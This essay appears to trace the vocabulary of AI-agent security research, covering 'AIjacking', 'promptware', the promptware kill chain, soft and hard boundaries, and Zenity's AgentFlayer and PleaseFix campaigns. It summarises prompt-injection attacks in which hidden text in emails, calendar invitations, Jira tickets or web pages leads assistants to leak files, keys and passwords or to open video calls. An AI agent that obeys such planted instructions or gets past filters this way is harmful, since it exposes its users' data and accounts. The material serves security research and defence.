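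In 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro had already used "goal hijacking" for a prompt injection that makes a model drop its original task and print a phrase chosen by the attacker. This term also refers to an outcome, though one less harmful than hijacking an agent that can send email.

The closest earlier term is "agent hijacking", which NIST used on 17 January 2025, three months before Bargury's post. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection. The report attributes it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, an explanation Bargury thought too narrow.

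NIST's tests do measure an outcome, however. Testers give an agent a legitimate task, during which it comes across text telling it to do something harmful, and they count it as hijacked if it does the harmful task. On an October 2024 version of Claude, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one written for that model succeeded 81%. In a separate set of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

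NIST's later usage is further from Bargury's. Its account of the red-teaming contest gives "indirect prompt injection" as another name for agent hijacking. In a request for information, NIST (2026) lists hijacking and backdoor attacks as separate risks, but Bargury's term would include some backdoor attacks, which rely on a trap hidden in a model. Bargury wasn't the first to use the word or the hijacking metaphor, but his definition is broader than any earlier one.

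### Who adopted the word, and who shared the idea

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reposted the Copilot Studio article on 16 July 2025 with "AIjacking" still in the title, but the repost isn't evidence that others had adopted the word. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's office software, mentioned it only when giving the article's title. In *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, published by Office 365 for IT Pros, he used the older term, "prompt injection". Redmond said he is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, which he thinks companies often exaggerate to enhance their credentials, but he took this one seriously because Microsoft had.

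KDnuggets' *Facing The Threat of AIjacking*, by the data science educator Vinod Chugani, adopts the term most clearly. Chugani uses it throughout and retells the Copilot Studio attack, but doesn't mention Bargury or Zenity. He defines AIjacking as manipulating agents "through prompt injection", which ties the term to the one method that Bargury wanted to get beyond. He also says real data was stolen, although Zenity had attacked its own replica.

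OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, came closer to Bargury's idea without using his word. Its list for AI agents, published in December 2025, begins with "Agent Goal Hijack" (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). OWASP's press release (2025) calls it "Agent Behavior Hijacking", so the wording wasn't quite settled even at the launch. The testing company LatticeFlow AI describes the risk as an attacker redirecting an agent through prompt injection, deceptive tool outputs, forged messages from other agents or poisoned data. The name therefore covers one outcome that several methods can produce, much as Bargury had proposed.

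Bargury was on the expert review board for OWASP's list, and Zenity's director of AI security and policy advocacy led the work on its Agent Goal Hijack entry. In Zenity's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the director wrote that attackers use prompt injection to redirect an agent's behaviour, but that goal hijacking involves more than malicious inputs. Bargury may have influenced the entry, but the term "goal hijacking" was already three years old, so the entry's name is weak evidence that he did. OWASP has a separate entry, "Rogue Agents", for AI that goes wrong by itself, which AIjacking doesn't cover.

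MITRE ATLAS adopted much of Zenity's research but not the word "AIjacking". In September 2025 it added 14 agent techniques and subtechniques developed with Zenity, such as poisoning an agent's memory, discovering its tools and using those tools to send data out. These names describe an attacker's individual steps, which is more useful to someone trying to detect them. The same release, listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), added "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered", so MITRE was still extending the older term "prompt injection". MITRE had used "hijacking" for the bank-details attack, but in the phrase "Financial Transaction Hijacking", which refers to hijacking the payment, not the agent.

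In June 2026 Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* introduced "Agentjacking", a word very similar to Bargury's "AIjacking". The attack begins with a false error report sent to Sentry, a service that developers use to track faults in their software. A coding agent reads the report and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine. Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations, and more than 100 agents acted on its test reports. Sentry added a content filter, but SC Media pointed out in *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* that agents still treat untrusted output as commands. Tenet's word refers to a particular kind of attack, so it is narrower than Bargury's, which covers any method.

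Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) still used the older term that month, explaining that prompt injection can bias a summariser's output but "can trigger an action" when the target is an agent. Bargury makes the same point about access and tools. Zenity has used the verb "hijack" more consistently than the noun "AIjacking". Bargury spoke of attackers who "silently hijack AI agents" in a press statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*, and CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* used the same verb for Zenity's research in August 2026.

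## Promptware, soft and hard boundaries, and the names of Zenity's attack campaigns

Besides Remote Copilot Execution and AIjacking, Bargury has used "promptware" for the emails and documents that carry such attacks, and "soft" and "hard" boundaries for the defences against them. Zenity has also given brand names to its own collections of findings.

### Managing hidden instructions like malware

In the August 2024 Zenity Labs article that defined ~RCE, Bargury described promptware as "content with hidden malicious instructions". He wrote that companies scanned every file that reached them by email or download, but did nothing to keep a stranger's hidden instructions out of Copilot. He liked the word because it comes "preloaded with expectations" about who is responsible for the problem, which tools to use and which trade-offs to accept. Nobody expects to eliminate malware, so people who hear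 the word may also expect promptware to be a threat they can only manage.

He based his argument on the history of antivirus software. Early products kept lists of known malicious files, and attackers got round them by altering the files. Newer products, called endpoint detection and response, watch what a program does on the computer and step in when it does something harmful. Bargury wanted AI defenders to make the same change and watch what Copilot does after it reads an email, instead of collecting examples of jailbreaks, which attackers can always reword. To do this, they would need their own detailed view of Copilot's activity inside Microsoft 365 and a way to interrupt it.

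The comparison supports the argument against relying on lists of bad samples, since a sentence is even easier to alter than a program. It works less well for detecting attacks by behaviour. A program that suddenly encrypts thousands of files is almost certainly malicious, but an email assistant routinely forwards invoices. Forwarding an invoice is theft only if a stranger asked for it, so a monitor has to work out whose request the assistant is carrying out, which is close to the problem the model itself fails at.

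Bargury also wanted to stop promptware on arrival, and told Schwartz that companies needed more tools to scan for it. Such scanners have to recognise hidden instructions, and attackers can reword those too. They may still be useful as one layer of defence among several, as spam filters are.

Zenity sells detection and response. A press release from Zenity (2026) advertises "real time detection, inline prevention and response", focused on how agents behave and which tools they use. The malware comparison supports buying a monitoring product more directly than it supports giving the assistant fewer tools, which has no license fee. Bargury's reading of antivirus history may well be right despite Zenity's commercial interest.

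### Who used the word first

Schwartz's article of 8 August 2024 attributes "promptware" to Bargury "and other researchers", so Bargury doesn't seem to have claimed the word as his own. It doesn't appear in the text of the slides that Black Hat published for his talk that day. The same month, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented "PromptWare" as a new family of malware in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*. Either group may have used the word first, or both may have picked it up elsewhere. The comparison with malware dates back to at least 2023, when Greshake's team gave a Black Hat talk subtitled "The Advent of AI Malware", which Willison links to in *Compromising LLMs*.

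Cohen and colleagues built two demonstrations. In one, the attacker's text sent an email assistant into an endless loop, which ran up charges for using the model and kept the assistant from doing its job. In the other, a customer got an online shop's chatbot to alter database tables, potentially to obtain a discount. The customer didn't need to know how the shop's system worked, because the prompt had the model examine what it could reach, list possible attacks, choose one and carry it out. This also meant that even the attacker couldn't predict the result. Cohen and colleagues called this sequence a kill chain, a security term for the stages of an attack.

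Ben Nassi continued to use the word "promptware". In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) also applied it to earlier research, including studies in which users got chatbots to explain how to build a bomb.

### The promptware kill chain

Nassi's group, by now including the security writer Bruce Schneier, published the fullest account in January 2026. The first version of *The Promptware Kill Chain* had three authors and five steps. The February version, by Brodt and colleagues, has seven stages and defines promptware as a "family of prompts engineered to behave like malware", which abuse an application's permissions and functions. The stages are:

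1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model, through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do what it would normally refuse, which is jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the model reports which files, tools and services it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays in the assistant's memory, or in a document the assistant will read again.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
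6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money or does some other harm.

In one example, from *Invitation Is All You Need!*, the attacker sends a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for Google's assistant. When the user asks about upcoming meetings, the assistant reads the title. The instructions tell it to wait until the user says something like "thank you" and then open a Zoom call, which streams video of the user to the attacker. This attack covers five stages, but not reconnaissance or command and control.

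Brodt and colleagues also compare prompt injection with SQL injection, script injection (getting an application to run the attacker's code, as in many attacks on websites) and command injection (getting an operating system to run the attacker's commands). All four result from a failure to keep instructions separate from data. Only prompt injection also works through images and sound, and only prompt injection can give different results from the same input. Its effects are most like those of script injection, because both let the attacker act freely within an application and can lead to remote code execution. This partly supports Bargury's ~RCE comparison, though Brodt and colleagues reserve the term "remote code execution" for attacks in which the agent runs actual code.

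They then sorted 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each one reached. According to the abstract, at least 21 reached four or more stages, but the breakdown by period adds up to 22, with none in 2023, seven in 2024 and fifteen since. No attack reached more than five stages, and only two achieved command and control through prompts alone.

Most of the 36 are demonstrations by researchers, so the increase shows what has become possible more than what criminals are doing. The number of stages is also a poor guide to the damage. In the case that Brodt and colleagues describe as the first real financial loss, somebody used a three-stage attack to talk an AI agent called Freysa into handing over $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

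Brodt and colleagues don't mention Bargury in the paper. They call these attacks promptware, cite Nassi's earlier work and list a Zenity Labs post only as one of the incidents. SC Media credited the framework to Schneier and his co-authors. If the word "promptware" lasts, it will probably be more because of Nassi and his colleagues than because of Bargury.

Bargury also uses "promptware" more narrowly than Brodt and colleagues do. For him, promptware arrives in the inbox, and the victim is the person whose assistant reads it. The Freysa case doesn't fit this, because the attacker typed openly to the agent, but Brodt and colleagues count it. Their definition covers any input that manipulates a model's behaviour, which would include the hidden sentence in David C's example of a job applicant's CV, though "malware" seems a strong word for that.

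In practice, Brodt and colleagues give similar advice, recommending that defenders assume the attacker's text will get in and stop the attack at a later stage. Bargury's monitoring of behaviour is one way to do this. In their review of defences, Brodt and colleagues found none aimed at reconnaissance. They also found that every measure that prevents an attack outright, instead of making it less likely, removes a significant part of what the application can do.

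### Soft and hard boundaries

Bargury had reached much the same conclusion the previous summer. The terms "soft boundary" and "hard boundary" come from Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, which he first posted on his own blog on 19 July 2025, just after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web browser to operate.

A soft boundary depends on a model recognising and following a limit. Bargury's examples are system instructions, training a model to ignore instructions in documents, and guardrails, which use another model to remove instructions from a document before the assistant reads it. Ordinary software enforces a hard boundary. His examples from outside AI are virtual machines, which seal one system off from another, and Django's database library, which builds database commands so that a visitor's text can't become part of them.

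Attackers can get past both kinds of boundary, but Bargury thinks the reasons differ. A hard boundary fails because of a software bug. Programmers can fix such bugs and, for some software, prove there are none. With a soft boundary, "there will always be a counter-example", and a bypass is "the system working as intended".

He offers no proof of this, but it is very plausible, because training can cover only some of the endless ways to word a request. But the claim doesn't cover how long it takes to find a counterexample. A barrier that stops 98% of attempts, the best case Ye and colleagues measured, is nearly useless against an attacker who can send a thousand emails unnoticed, but fairly good if the company notices the first ten.

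Hard boundaries also have weaknesses. Bargury named three hard boundaries in AI products: Salesforce's assistant Einstein didn't read the results of its own database searches, Microsoft Copilot didn't display images, and ChatGPT checked image addresses before loading them. He added "until someone finds a bypass" to each. Within three weeks he presented successful attacks on Einstein and ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT attack sent data out through an invisible image.

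In a later case, Zenity showed that an attacker could use Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to read files on the user's computer. Perplexity then blocked the addresses that lead to local files. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that the company's researchers got past this hard boundary twice, each time by writing the address in a form the filter didn't recognise. These were bugs, as Bargury's definition predicts. But a filter that lists forbidden addresses has much the same weakness as an antivirus product that lists known files. "Hard" refers to what enforces a limit and indicates little about its strength. A browser agent with no means of opening files would have been much harder to get round.

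Bargury admits that hard boundaries "nerf the agent", and compares imposing them to a surgeon removing a whole organ out of caution. He also thinks market pressure leads companies to remove them. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft had removed links from Copilot's answers, and OpenAI had kept its first browsing agent in a separate experimental product. He wrote that all three limits were gone by July 2025.

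He gives two arguments for soft boundaries. The first is that they work anywhere, whereas a hard boundary requires full knowledge of the surrounding system, which isn't available for an agent that moves between many companies' websites. The second is that AI labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence, which could presumably enforce a soft boundary strictly. Bargury doesn't take this very seriously ("Do you feel the AGI?"), but he concedes that scores on the relevant tests are rising, and shows ChatGPT refusing to store a false memory that he had planted in a document. However, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune in December 2025 that OpenAI itself expected some attacks on AI browsers to continue indefinitely.

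Independent research gives some support for hard limits. University of Washington researchers got one website to steal information from another through ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and found the conditions for similar attacks in three other browsers. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

The vocabulary also suits Zenity's business, though not as well as "promptware" does. Zenity competes with companies that sell guardrails, and "soft" is an unflattering word for their products. But Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI had to build the hard boundaries Bargury praised, and Zenity can't sell those. In his post, Bargury writes that "the solution is simple" and then breaks off mid-sentence, apparently as a joke.

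### Control of data flow

Bargury wrote in the same post that only strict control of data flow had kept his team from achieving 0click exploits. This seems to conflict with his note four months later, in which he called separating instructions from data "pointless".

Most of the conflict disappears because controlling data flow doesn't require a model to keep instructions and data apart internally. Bargury doubts that a model can do this, and the July post says flatly that "instructions are data". He gives the example of Copilot, which could start a web search after reading a search result from the company's files. Microsoft could have given the reading to a separate agent that couldn't search the web. A stranger's note might still fool that agent, but the agent couldn't send anything out.

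Google DeepMind's CaMeL also controls data flow with software. If Bargury trusts this method in Copilot, he has little reason to dismiss it in CaMeL.

Controlling data flow can't stop the bank-details attack, though, because any useful assistant must be able to read an email and repeat its contents. Brodt and colleagues describe a similar gap in designs that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but may still change a step's details, such as the address an email goes to.

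### AgentFlayer and the meaning of "0click"

Bargury and Sharbat presented AgentFlayer at Black Hat on 6 August 2025. Zenity (2025) described it in a press release as a set of "0click exploit chains" against AI agents used in business. Two days later Bargury listed the affected products in *Pwn the Enterprise*. They include Cursor, an AI code editor, connected to the task tracker Jira:

| Product | What the attacker could do | Bargury's label | Outcome reported |
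|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Google Drive | Find secret keys in the user's files and leak them; plant lasting instructions in memory | 0click | Original attack blocked; $1,111 bounty |
| Copilot Studio | Extract a customer service agent's data | 0click | Original attack blocked; $8,000 bounty |
| Cursor with Jira | Collect passwords and keys from a developer's computer | 0click | Cursor called it a known issue |
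| Salesforce Einstein | Change customers' email addresses so that their mail went through the attacker | 0click | Salesforce said it was working on a fix |
| Gemini and Microsoft Copilot | Give the user false payment details or phishing links | 1click | Reports closed |

Zenity Labs explains "0click" as "no user interaction". The Copilot Studio attack fits that description, since an incoming email was enough to start the agent. But the Cursor attack begins when a developer asks Cursor to look up Jira tickets, and the Einstein attack begins when a sales representative asks about customer cases.

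*Pwn the Enterprise* defines the term differently. In a 1click attack the user does one ill-advised thing, such as clicking a link, and in a 0click attack they have "nothing tangible they can do to protect themselves". The term therefore depends on whether the victim made a mistake, which is a useful distinction because security training can't help people who only asked their assistant an ordinary question. 0click in this sense is a weaker claim than "no user interaction", which is what readers who know zero-click attacks on phones will expect.

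### PleaseFix

Zenity disclosed PleaseFix on 3 March 2026 as a family of vulnerabilities in AI browsers, starting with Comet. In one attack, a user asked Comet to accept a calendar invitation, and instructions hidden in the invitation caused it to send local files to the attacker. In another, Comet revealed passwords from the password manager 1Password. In its press release, Zenity calls the first attack "0-click", meaning that it needs no user interaction, but also says that it starts with a request from the user.

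By August the name covered five browsers: Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot Edge. According to Zenity, one email and a request to summarise the inbox were enough to make Claude leak the user's Gmail, share their Google Drive and help take over their Slack account, even in a mode where it should ask before acting. Another technique plants false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later treats as facts about the user. This technique needs a click by the user or the agent, so it isn't always 0click, even by Bargury's looser definition.

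The name PleaseFix is based on ClickFix, a trick in which a website shows a false error message and persuades the visitor to paste in a command that supposedly fixes it. In ClickFix the attacker persuades a person with legitimate access, and in PleaseFix an AI agent with such access. The comparison conveys urgency well, since most security teams already know ClickFix. It is less useful as a guide to remedies, because a company can train its staff not to paste commands but has to rely on the vendor to train the agent. PleaseFix also needs no false error, so the attack has nothing to do with fixing anything.

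A newcomer might take "PleaseFix" for a plea to the browser makers. Some makers did issue fixes, while others said that the browser was working as intended, but Bargury told CTech that the problem "is not a bug we can patch away". His conference abstract, *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), is also unclear about whether the problem is a vulnerability. It describes the browsers' weaknesses as "design choices, not vulnerabilities", but then introduces PleaseFix as "a new vulnerability class".

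### Brands, terms and the press

AgentFlayer is Zenity's brand name for its own findings, whereas "promptware" and "soft boundary" are general terms that other researchers can apply to theirs. The name's meaning has already shifted in Brodt and colleagues' list of incidents, where "AgentFlayer" refers only to the attack on Cursor.

Zenity describes PleaseFix as a class of attacks that applies "wherever an agent interprets untrusted content as executable input". That is close to a definition of indirect prompt injection, the technique named in the March press release. Notebookcheck also called PleaseFix an attack class, but used the name for Zenity's own findings. The name works as a brand until other researchers apply it to attacks they have found themselves.

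Some outlets quickly adopted Zenity's brand names. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* and eSecurity Planet both used "AgentFlayer", and SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) used "PleaseFix" on the day of the announcement. Other articles, including SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* and Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability*, led with the findings and left the brand out of their headlines and opening lines. Ynetnews used "zero-click" instead. The OECD incident monitor's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) summarised the 2026 research with the older terms "prompt-injection" and "zero-click".

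The general terms got less coverage than the campaign names. "Promptware" appeared in Schwartz's article in 2024 and later in writing by Schneier and his colleagues. "Hard boundaries" appeared in a subheading of Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* (2026), a report on Zenity's own disclosure. Press releases explain much of the difference, since Zenity sent reporters one with the name AgentFlayer in its headline. Researchers outside Zenity have made more use of "promptware", which was not promoted through press releases in the same way.

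The brands are also useful for raising money. *Zenity Raises $125 Million*, published by Intel Capital, an investor in Zenity, calls AgentFlayer "groundbreaking". Zenity announced that funding in the same week as its 2026 Black Hat talk on PleaseFix, and its PleaseFix page ends by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. This commercial interest is a reason to be sceptical when Zenity describes an attack as a new class, but not to doubt the attacks themselves, several of which vendors fixed or paid for. Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026) reported that PleaseFix won the Pwnie Award for the year's best AI security research. Bargury had said of this research, "This is not a bug", but five months later Zenity announced the prize on Twitter as the award for "Best AI Security Bug".
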